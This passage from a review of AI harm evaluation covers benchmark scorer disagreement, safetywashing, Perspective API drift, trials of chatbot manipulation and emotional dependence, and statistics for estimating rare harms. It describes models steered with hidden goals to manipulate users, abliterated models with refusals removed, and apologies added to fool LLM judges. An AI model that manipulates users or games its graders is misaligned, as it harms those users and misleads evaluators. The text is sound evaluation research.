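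The researchers ran all five prompt sets on 13 open models, kept one reply to each prompt, and applied all five scorers to every reply. This gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer for each model. Any difference between two scorers on the same prompts must come from the scoring, because the replies are identical.

The replies to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts show how large the differences can be:

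| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Share of these replies it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

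The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly everything in the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared model rankings.

The researchers also measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when they changed the scorer and 0.099 when they changed the prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. They call the result suggestive because their sample is small.

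Rankings were steady at the extremes. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination, and two abliterated models, which had been edited to remove their refusal behaviour, stayed among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance shifted by nine places depending on the combination. A regulator is most likely to need a benchmark for models in the middle, since the extremes are fairly obvious without one.

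The study's four standard models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other nine are edited or fine-tuned open models, so larger commercial systems could behave differently. The study also tests each scorer only as a whole, so it cannot show whether the judge model, the instructions or the threshold causes most of the disagreement.

### The multitrait-multimethod test

In 1959 Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure the separate traits that their names suggest. The researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. Suppose that benchmarks A and B both have a fraud category and a privacy category. The convergent correlation compares how models rank on fraud in A and on fraud in B. The discriminant correlation compares how they rank on fraud in A and on privacy in A. If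 the fraud scores mainly reflect fraud, then

ρ(fraud in A, fraud in B) > ρ(fraud in A, privacy in A)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the inequality is reversed, a model's rank depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm named in the category.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran this test on ten categories, averaging over the benchmarks that include each one.

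| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
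| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass, and three of those pass by less than 0.01, a margin that chance could easily produce with 13 models. Fraud passes by more, but its score may mostly reflect a general tendency to comply, because a model that ranks as unsafe on fraud usually ranks as unsafe on everything else in the same benchmark. The abliterated models probably strengthen this pattern.

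Privacy benchmarks fall far short of measuring one thing. A model's ranking on one is a poor guide to its ranking on another. When the researchers read the prompts that divided the scorers most, they found many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step detail. Scorers also disagreed about replies that refused a request but explained the topic.

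Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe this analysis as exploratory. They matched categories by label, but two benchmarks may put quite different prompts under "privacy". Some of the disagreement could therefore reflect different definitions rather than faulty scoring. Someone who sees only a privacy score cannot tell which definition the benchmark used.

Manipulation and emotional dependence are not among the ten categories. They probably resemble privacy more than fraud, because the same sentence can be harmful or harmless depending on who reads it and why.

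### Safety scores that follow general ability

A benchmark can also measure something other than harm. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores were distinct from general ability. They combined each model's results in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge into a capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted combination that varies most from model to model, and it captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

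Some alignment benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which uses language models to grade how well replies match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two alignment measures looked much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

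A high correlation between capability and a safety score makes the score weak evidence that a company's safety work achieved anything, since training a larger model might have raised the score just as much. The score could still be accurate, because more capable models may be safer in some ways, such as making fewer mistakes about drug doses.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 open and closed models and 56 benchmarks, and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Model rankings often correlated only weakly between benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias or refusal, and for some pairs the correlation was close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour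 the correlation with capability was negative.

The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its items describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The passage does not contain the answer, so the correct option is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a company that improves a model's reasoning may appear to have reduced the model's bias.

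Desai and colleagues also looked at scoring format in benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they separated benchmarks that use an LLM judge from the others, a shared format strongly predicted similar rankings (coefficient 0.526), but a shared concept did not (−0.058). When they used three formats instead, both mattered, but format still mattered about twice as much. They warn that weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are poorly built, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently.

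### Several behaviours in one HarmBench score

HarmBench is a set of about 400 prompts designed to get a model to do something harmful. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether a model's HarmBench score could represent a single attribute, its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They used published results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Three other datasets on the leaderboard that might measure the same tendency were nearly useless for comparing these models, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

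Their first test used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form here, the probability that model i passes prompt j is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, a is how sharply the prompt separates models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If HarmBench measures one attribute, a single θ for each model should predict its passes and failures about as well as several would.

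One attribute did not predict the results as well as several. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and scored predictions of them by log-loss, which is lower for better forecasts. The best version with one attribute scored 0.322, while a version with separate attributes for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. Copyright requests differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends largely on what a model memorised. Without the copyright prompts, two attributes still predicted better than one, but the gap was smaller (0.278 for two, 0.293 for one).

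A quarter of HarmBench's prompts concern copyright, so a developer could raise a model's score considerably by removing books from the training data, even if the model remained just as willing to help with a cyberattack.

The second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If one attribute determines the score, models with the same overall refusal tendency should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever built them. Matched models from the two developers had different pass rates on 13 prompts, but on only one of these after the researchers matched models separately within each of the three request types. This is consistent with the single score mixing different behaviours, but the narrower matching could also hide real differences between the developers, because it estimates refusal from the same prompts that it tests. The results also depend on HELM's two LLM judges,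 and the researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scorer.

### The same question in another format

Combining several benchmarks might seem to solve the problem. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how well a combined score would hold up, using six leading models of early 2026, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored replies. The relevant statistic comes from generalizability theory:

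G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(error))

V(model) is the variation between models that persists across test conditions, and V(error) is the variation in their combined scores that comes from the particular benchmarks and conditions chosen. Gringras estimates G at 0.251, which would mean that about a quarter of the variation in combined scores reflects stable differences between models. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the true value could be anywhere from useless to very good. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the work as showing near-zero generalizability, a stronger claim than this interval supports. Gringras concludes more modestly that such an uncertain number should not decide whether a model is released.

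Scores on harm benchmarks can change with the question format. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the share of replies that resisted sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) was 19.6 percentage points higher, and the share of unbiased replies on BBQ was 4.8 points higher. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 resisting sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. An LLM judge scored the open-ended answers and a simple program scored the multiple-choice ones, so the differences may come partly from the scoring.

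Small scoring decisions had large effects elsewhere in the project. If Gringras had identified refusals by keywords instead of an LLM judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated. A bug in a text-matching rule also briefly created a false 48-point gap on a control test. Gringras found the bug by reading the replies alongside their scores.

### What sways an automated judge

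An LLM judge can respond to features of a reply that have nothing to do with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges, all models from 2023 and 2024, on replies to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, they made a second version of a reply by adding an apology at the start, which said that a chatbot cannot respond to such a request. The harmful text was unchanged, so the judge should have called the two versions equally safe.

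Most judges favoured the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo picked it almost every time, for a net preference of 97%. One judge, Command R, favoured the copy without the apology by a net 49%, and the larger Command R Plus nearly always called a tie.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, in which judges compared replies from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points. The order of the two replies mattered more, shifting win rates by as much as 29 points. Newer judges may resist these tricks better. But where apologies do work, they make a metric misleading when developers are rewarded for their scores, because adding one takes almost no effort.

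Researchers usually check an automated judge against human raters, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to superficial features such as apologies. If most of the safe replies in a test set begin with an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will agree with the human raters on most of those replies. Panels of several models did better than single judges, but even the best remained sensitive to such features.

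Published agreement figures can also mislead because two judges who each flag 5% of replies at random will agree on about 90% of them. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 didn't report a corrected figure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may differ across the field. Even high corrected agreement shows only that the judges respond to the same thing, which could be an apology in the reply rather than harm.

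### Perspective API

For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxic language with Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Since 2017 it has scored any short text from 0 to 1, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Some used it to measure abuse on social media, some to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and some to grade language models. A model trained on data filtered by Perspective could then get a good grade from Perspective, which would miss the same kinds of toxic text at both stages.

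It was never quite clear what Jigsaw's toxicity classifier measured. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions to human labellers treated either condition as enough. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxicity does not always drive people away. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw found that its classifier scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

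Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering its versions, so the same text could receive a different score later. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used dataset from 2020, contained 21,744 prompts that Perspective had scored as toxic. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues resubmitted the same texts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Perspective scored only 11,676 as toxic.

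Rankings also changed when the researchers rescored stored outputs from 37 language models on the HELM leaderboard, which was only about six months old. Thirteen models received a different toxicity figure, which changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd with the same output. For one technique for reducing toxicity, a main measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, also on unchanged text. A reader who compared the new figure with an older result for a rival method would have attributed the effect of Jigsaw's update to the technique.

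Retraining the model made sense because slurs and coded insults change, and a frozen classifier gradually misses more of them. Keeping the old versions available would have let researchers compare results over time. That is no longer possible, and the service itself will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can still study how it behaved.

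Perspective's influence will persist in the benchmarks it helped to build. HarmEval's designers, whose benchmark is one of the five in the crossed study, used Perspective to select highly toxic prompts. Scores for HarmEval's prompts had an average standard deviation of 0.197 between scorers, the most disagreement among the four prompt sets for which Khan and Hadfield-Menell discuss this figure. They suggest that selecting for toxic wording produced prompts whose answers were neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.

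### The case for strict rubrics and concrete harms

Several of the same studies also contain evidence that harm scores can be stable. In the crossed study, scores from the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied least when the prompts changed (0.056). Scores from HEx-PHI, whose scorer refers to an explicit policy, varied by 0.090. Scores from HarmEval's broad question about ethical concern and StrongREJECT's combined rating both varied by about 0.14. Scorers also agreed more on prompts that the designers had chosen for their specific answers. For six fairly concrete categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm, different benchmarks ranked models similarly, with correlations of roughly 0.78 to 0.85.

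Desai and colleagues found one pair of safety concepts that behaves much as measurement theory predicts. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also declines harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, and predicting the results required treating refusal and over-refusal as separate attributes. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench matched its own label much better than it did reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Its designers had a specific failure in mind, which may be why it worked.

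A regulator who wants to know whether a model writes usable phishing emails can therefore probably get a repeatable answer, especially if the developer publishes the full scoring setup and shows that the result holds with a different judge. But a scorer strict enough to give repeatable results may miss some harmful replies. The strict JailbreakBench scorer flagged 12% of the replies to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, and some of the other 88% may have given partial help that a determined person could use.

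The approach is also harder to apply to manipulation. A phishing email is harmful because of what it contains, so a rubric can list the contents. A comparable rubric for manipulation might count replies that invent a deadline. Judges could apply that rule consistently, but a chatbot that relied on guilt would score zero. If the rubric also covered guilt, the judge would have to decide when an appeal to someone's feelings is unfair, and scorers are likely to disagree about that, as they did about privacy.

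## Experiments that set the metric beside the effect on people

To find out whether an automated score predicts what happens to people, researchers have to measure both. They usually assign volunteers at random to different versions of a chatbot, run the metric on the transcripts, and measure each person's beliefs, choices or wellbeing before and after. Because assignment is random, a difference in outcomes between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. Comparing the metric's scores with these outcomes tests the metric's criterion validity.

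### Manipulative cues and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 crowdworkers and the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first rated their view on a question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public, on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group then read cards whose arguments leaned one way. The other two groups chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of shifting their view in a set direction. Under explicit steering, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it received only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

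Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's goal, and as strengthened if the person did not start out opposed and moved at least half of the remaining distance. They also offered participants choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen, and in the health experiments, they could trade their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they debriefed everyone at the end.

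The harm metric was an LLM judge that looked for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which means blaming or disparaging an outside group. It scored only the policy conversations, because the team had validated it only on that subject. The counts that Akbulut and colleagues published give these results for the policy experiments:

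| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Opposed participants whose belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Other participants whose belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Talking to the model changed more minds than reading the cards, so the experiment could detect influence. Explicit steering more than tripled the cue rate but hardly changed the outcomes, and none of the differences between the two steered groups was statistically significant. Someone who saw only the cue rates would have expected the explicitly steered model to be much more effective.

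Mistakes by the judge cannot easily explain this. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, then

gap in flag rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × gap in true rates

The bracketed term is at most 1, so the true gap in cue rates is at least as wide as the measured gap of 21.5 percentage points. One possible explanation is that the cues replaced other persuasive content, such as facts, since the instruction to manipulate probably changed the whole reply.

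Explicit steering did make a difference in some of the other experiments. In health, it flipped the beliefs of 55% of opposed participants, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering and 46% with the cards. In finance, it strengthened 49% of beliefs, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering. Without cue counts for those conversations, it is unclear whether extra cues caused these differences.

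Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether individual cues were correlated with outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the model's direction if it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs if it had used othering or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These results correct an earlier version that contained a data-filtering error. The team did not adjust for the number of correlations it tested, so some could be due to chance. It also did not control when the model used each cue. If the model appealed to fear when people resisted, fear appeals would seem to fail even if they worked.

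Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success, because some correlations were positive and others negative, and the two kinds of steering often had similar effects. Adding up all eight cues may hide some of the signal, since the total gives equal weight to cues associated with more persuasion and cues associated with less. A weighted total might predict better, but a new trial would be needed to confirm this.

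Outcomes also differed between countries on every measure in every domain. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A metric that predicted belief change well could therefore predict behaviour poorly, and a metric validated in Britain might not work in India.

### What predicts a change of belief

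At least one other detector has the same problem as the DeepMind judge. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, which was sometimes harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it, and sometimes meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

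The researchers then applied the prompts from four existing detection methods to the transcripts and compared nine resulting scores with the size of each person's change in belief. Eight of the nine had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, had a correlation of only 0.137.

The transcripts did contain some information about who would change their mind. When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final rating, the correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Some of that correlation may come from the starting rating, which the models also received, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. The predictions were also imprecise. GPT-4o's typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone.

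A much simpler metric, the number of fact-checkable claims, seems to predict persuasion better, at least for groups. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, across 18,978 conversations. Groups whose persuaders made more of these claims tended to change their attitudes more. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, down from nearly 300, it lost its 4-point advantage over debaters who had trained against it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also relates claim counts to attitudes, averaging both for each randomly assigned prompt.

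Group averages usually correlate more strongly than individual results because personal differences cancel out. A correlation between averages may be good enough for comparing two products, but it doesn't identify which users changed their minds. Raising the number of checkable claims also doesn't guarantee a larger effect. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more of these claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

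The bigger problem is that a claim count predicts influence, which may be harmless or even good. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Giving people a lot of accurate facts is a standard example of honest persuasion, so a regulator that chose its manipulation metric by how well it predicted belief change could penalise chatbots for being informative. Akbulut and colleagues avoid calling their own outcome measure "manipulative efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the changes they recorded.

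To save money, evaluators sometimes have a second language model play the person, which can distort both the metric and the outcome. Under explicit steering, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real people. Language models that stand in for humans also give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, according to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026). Automated persuasion tests often disagree with one another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine such tests on the same 15 models and found an average rank correlation of only 0.25 among the eight reliable ones.

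### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out a similar comparison for loneliness and dependence. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe 25 automated classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1. Each prompts a language model with one question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one detects something, narrower classifiers check the individual messages. A single positive message is enough to flag the conversation, so long conversations are more prone to false positives.

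The two organisations used the classifiers in a four-week randomised trial, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed the study. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, either by text, with a neutral voice or with a more emotionally engaging voice. Some received a personal topic each day, some an impersonal one, and some chose their own. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

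The classifiers tracked loneliness better than dependence. People who started out lonelier or had less contact with others had more conversations with emotional cues. Phang and colleagues did not find a similar pattern for people with higher initial dependence or problematic use, which the study first measured after a week. Someone using the classifiers to find dependent users might therefore find mostly lonely ones.

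Heavy users triggered the classifiers more often and also reported more dependence. However, a simple log of time spent would also have identified these users. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so they cannot say how much of the dependence heavy use caused. People with less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more.

The researchers randomly assigned topics and modes, which allows a better test of whether conditions with more emotional cues also produced more dependence. Personal topics led to more cues from both users and the chatbot than freely chosen topics, but to slightly less dependence and problematic use after adjusting for time spent. Conversations were more emotional in text than in voice, and dependence was also higher with text. The classifier results therefore matched the direction of the difference in dependence for modes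 but not for topics, an inconsistency of the kind described in surrogate endpoint theory.

Counting good behaviour would also have been misleading. Fang and colleagues found that 47% of ChatGPT's messages were empathetic in text, 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. The text version also reminded people more often of the value of human relationships. Yet text users ended up lonelier and more dependent than people who spent as much time with either voice.

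These differences were small, and adjusting for time spent talking makes them harder to interpret because the voice modes led people to talk longer. The advantages of voice also shrank with heavy use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

### When a higher score means less attachment

A trial by Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user, a behaviour that a metric might count. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1). They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait.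 A separate study of 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking rose steadily with the setting.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking setting of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, the most relationship-seeking version. A company that turned its chatbot down from 1 to 0.5 would therefore get a better score on a metric of relationship-seeking behaviour, but its users would probably become more attached. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, so for many current products more relationship-seeking probably means more attachment.

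Early user ratings were also a poor guide. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

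Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person developed the pattern. This is the closest chatbot research has come to the exposure studies behind pollution limits, although it links the chatbot's behaviour to a warning sign rather than an illness.

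To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. The 44% who did reported much more distress about separation than the others. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards. This behavioural measure therefore also needs some interpretation.

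### Harms that trials cannot test

Ethics rules prevent researchers from causing the most serious harms. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investments and small bonuses, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics like self-harm and illegal activity. A metric might predict small financial losses but not the loss of someone's savings, or the reverse.

Rare harms are also hard to detect in trials of this size. Even if none of the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial had suffered a serious breakdown because of the chatbot, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a group of 981 would still have no cases about one time in twenty. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, and 3 in 1,000 of them would be more than 1.2 million people. The people most at risk may also be less likely to join or finish a trial, so only data from ordinary use could settle the question.

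Four weeks is too short for many kinds of dependence to develop, and most of the persuasion studies measured beliefs straight after a single conversation. When people are paid $100 to talk to a chatbot every day, researchers also cannot tell whether they would have come back without the money. Phang and colleagues suspect that assigning topics and voices made emotional use less common.

Chatbots change quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. A company that validated its manipulation metric on last year's model would therefore have to show that the metric still works on this year's.

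### If manipulation is wrong even when it fails

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always involves process harm, because it tries to get around a person's ability to reason. A landlord who lies to frighten a tenant into leaving has wronged her even if she sees through the lie and stays. On this view, a count of manipulative cues can be valid without predicting changes in belief or behaviour.

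The weak link to outcomes does not refute a cue count that is meant only to measure wrongful treatment. But the count still has to agree with some standard for what wrongful treatment is, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The DeepMind judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against ordinary human raters was only 57.3%. Experts who labelled a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance, and with the ordinary raters no more than chance.

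It is also unclear whether the transcript shows that the user was wronged. For Shen and colleagues, manipulation involves pursuing a hidden aim that the user has no reason to suspect. In the DeepMind experiments, the model had a hidden goal in every conversation, but under non-explicit steering the judge found no cues in 91% of the replies. If hiding the goal is what wrongs the user, the cue count missed most of the wrongdoing, which an auditor could have found by reading the model's instructions.

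A count of wrongful tactics could support a rule that bans those tactics, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who don't crash, but the count could not show how much damage a chatbot does. If appeals to fear and guilt put people off, a company that removed them to improve its score might make its chatbot more persuasive. Some laws also require evidence about outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

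The argument is much weaker for emotional dependence. There is usually nothing wrong with a chatbot asking a lonely man about his day or telling him it enjoyed the conversation. People worry about how a year of such conversations will affect him, so a metric of dependence is useful only if it predicts that effect.

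## Rates of harm reported from live services

Trials with a few thousand volunteers are too small to detect rare harms, but chatbot companies have conversations from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run detectors on these conversations and published how often signs of serious harm appear. Most of the rates are well below 1%.

### Estimating a rare harm from flags

When a harm is that rare, most flags can be false, as in the earlier example of a manipulation detector. Even if that detector's specificity were 99.5%, with prevalence still at 0.1% and sensitivity at 90%, its flag rate would be about 0.59%, almost six times the true prevalence, and about 85% of its flags would be false.

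An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can work backwards to the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening, and researchers now apply it to LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation for the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

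In the example, the numerator is 0.005895 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.000895 and the denominator is 0.895, so the estimate is the correct 0.1%.

The correction is fragile when harm is rare, because false alarms account for 0.50 of the 0.59 percentage points and the estimate depends on the small remainder. Assuming a specificity of 99.6% doubles the estimate to 0.21%, while assuming 99.4% lowers it to −0.01%, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% only raises the estimate to 0.11%. Human reviewers would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, and even then the estimate could be anywhere from about zero to 0.2%.

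### Repairing the estimate with human labels

Prediction-powered inference works without knowing either error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a machine's labels for a large dataset and correct them with human labels for a small random sample:

estimate = average flag in all conversations − average of (flag − human label) in the sample

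Detector flags and human labels are both coded as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. In the example, the detector would overstate harm by about 0.49 percentage points in the sample, and subtracting that from 0.59% gives a corrected rate of about 0.10%. The method works without assumptions about how good the detector is, but in its basic form the sample and the large dataset must come from the same population.

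A poor detector still makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the detector's errors are about five times as common as harmful conversations, so the confidence interval would be more than twice as wide as if the reviewers had just counted the harmful conversations in their sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) discusses PPI++, a refinement that gives a weak detector less weight. With the best weight, about 0.15 here, using the detector would reduce the number of human labels needed by roughly one in seven.

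In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined the Rogan-Gladen correction with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and used 200 human labels to correct its scores. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

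They also asked when correcting a judge with human labels gives a better estimate than using the same labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena data, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. By their formula, the detector in the example is far from good enough, because its corrected estimate would have about six times the variance of the human one.

The detector becomes much more useful if it guides which conversations the reviewers read. Suppose they label 1,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. They should find about 150 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and one among the unflagged. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives an estimate of the overall rate with a typical error of 0.012 percentage points, compared with 0.030 for 11,000 conversations chosen at random from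 all traffic. The estimate is still sensitive to the few harmful conversations the detector misses. Finding none in the unflagged sample would put it at about 0.09%, and finding three would put it at 0.12%.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly labeled one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they would double the estimate in the example. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right label or have a rule for settling disagreements. That is a strong assumption for manipulation, where the experts in Google DeepMind's study agreed with the judge on hard cases only slightly more often than chance.

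### Why a correction expires

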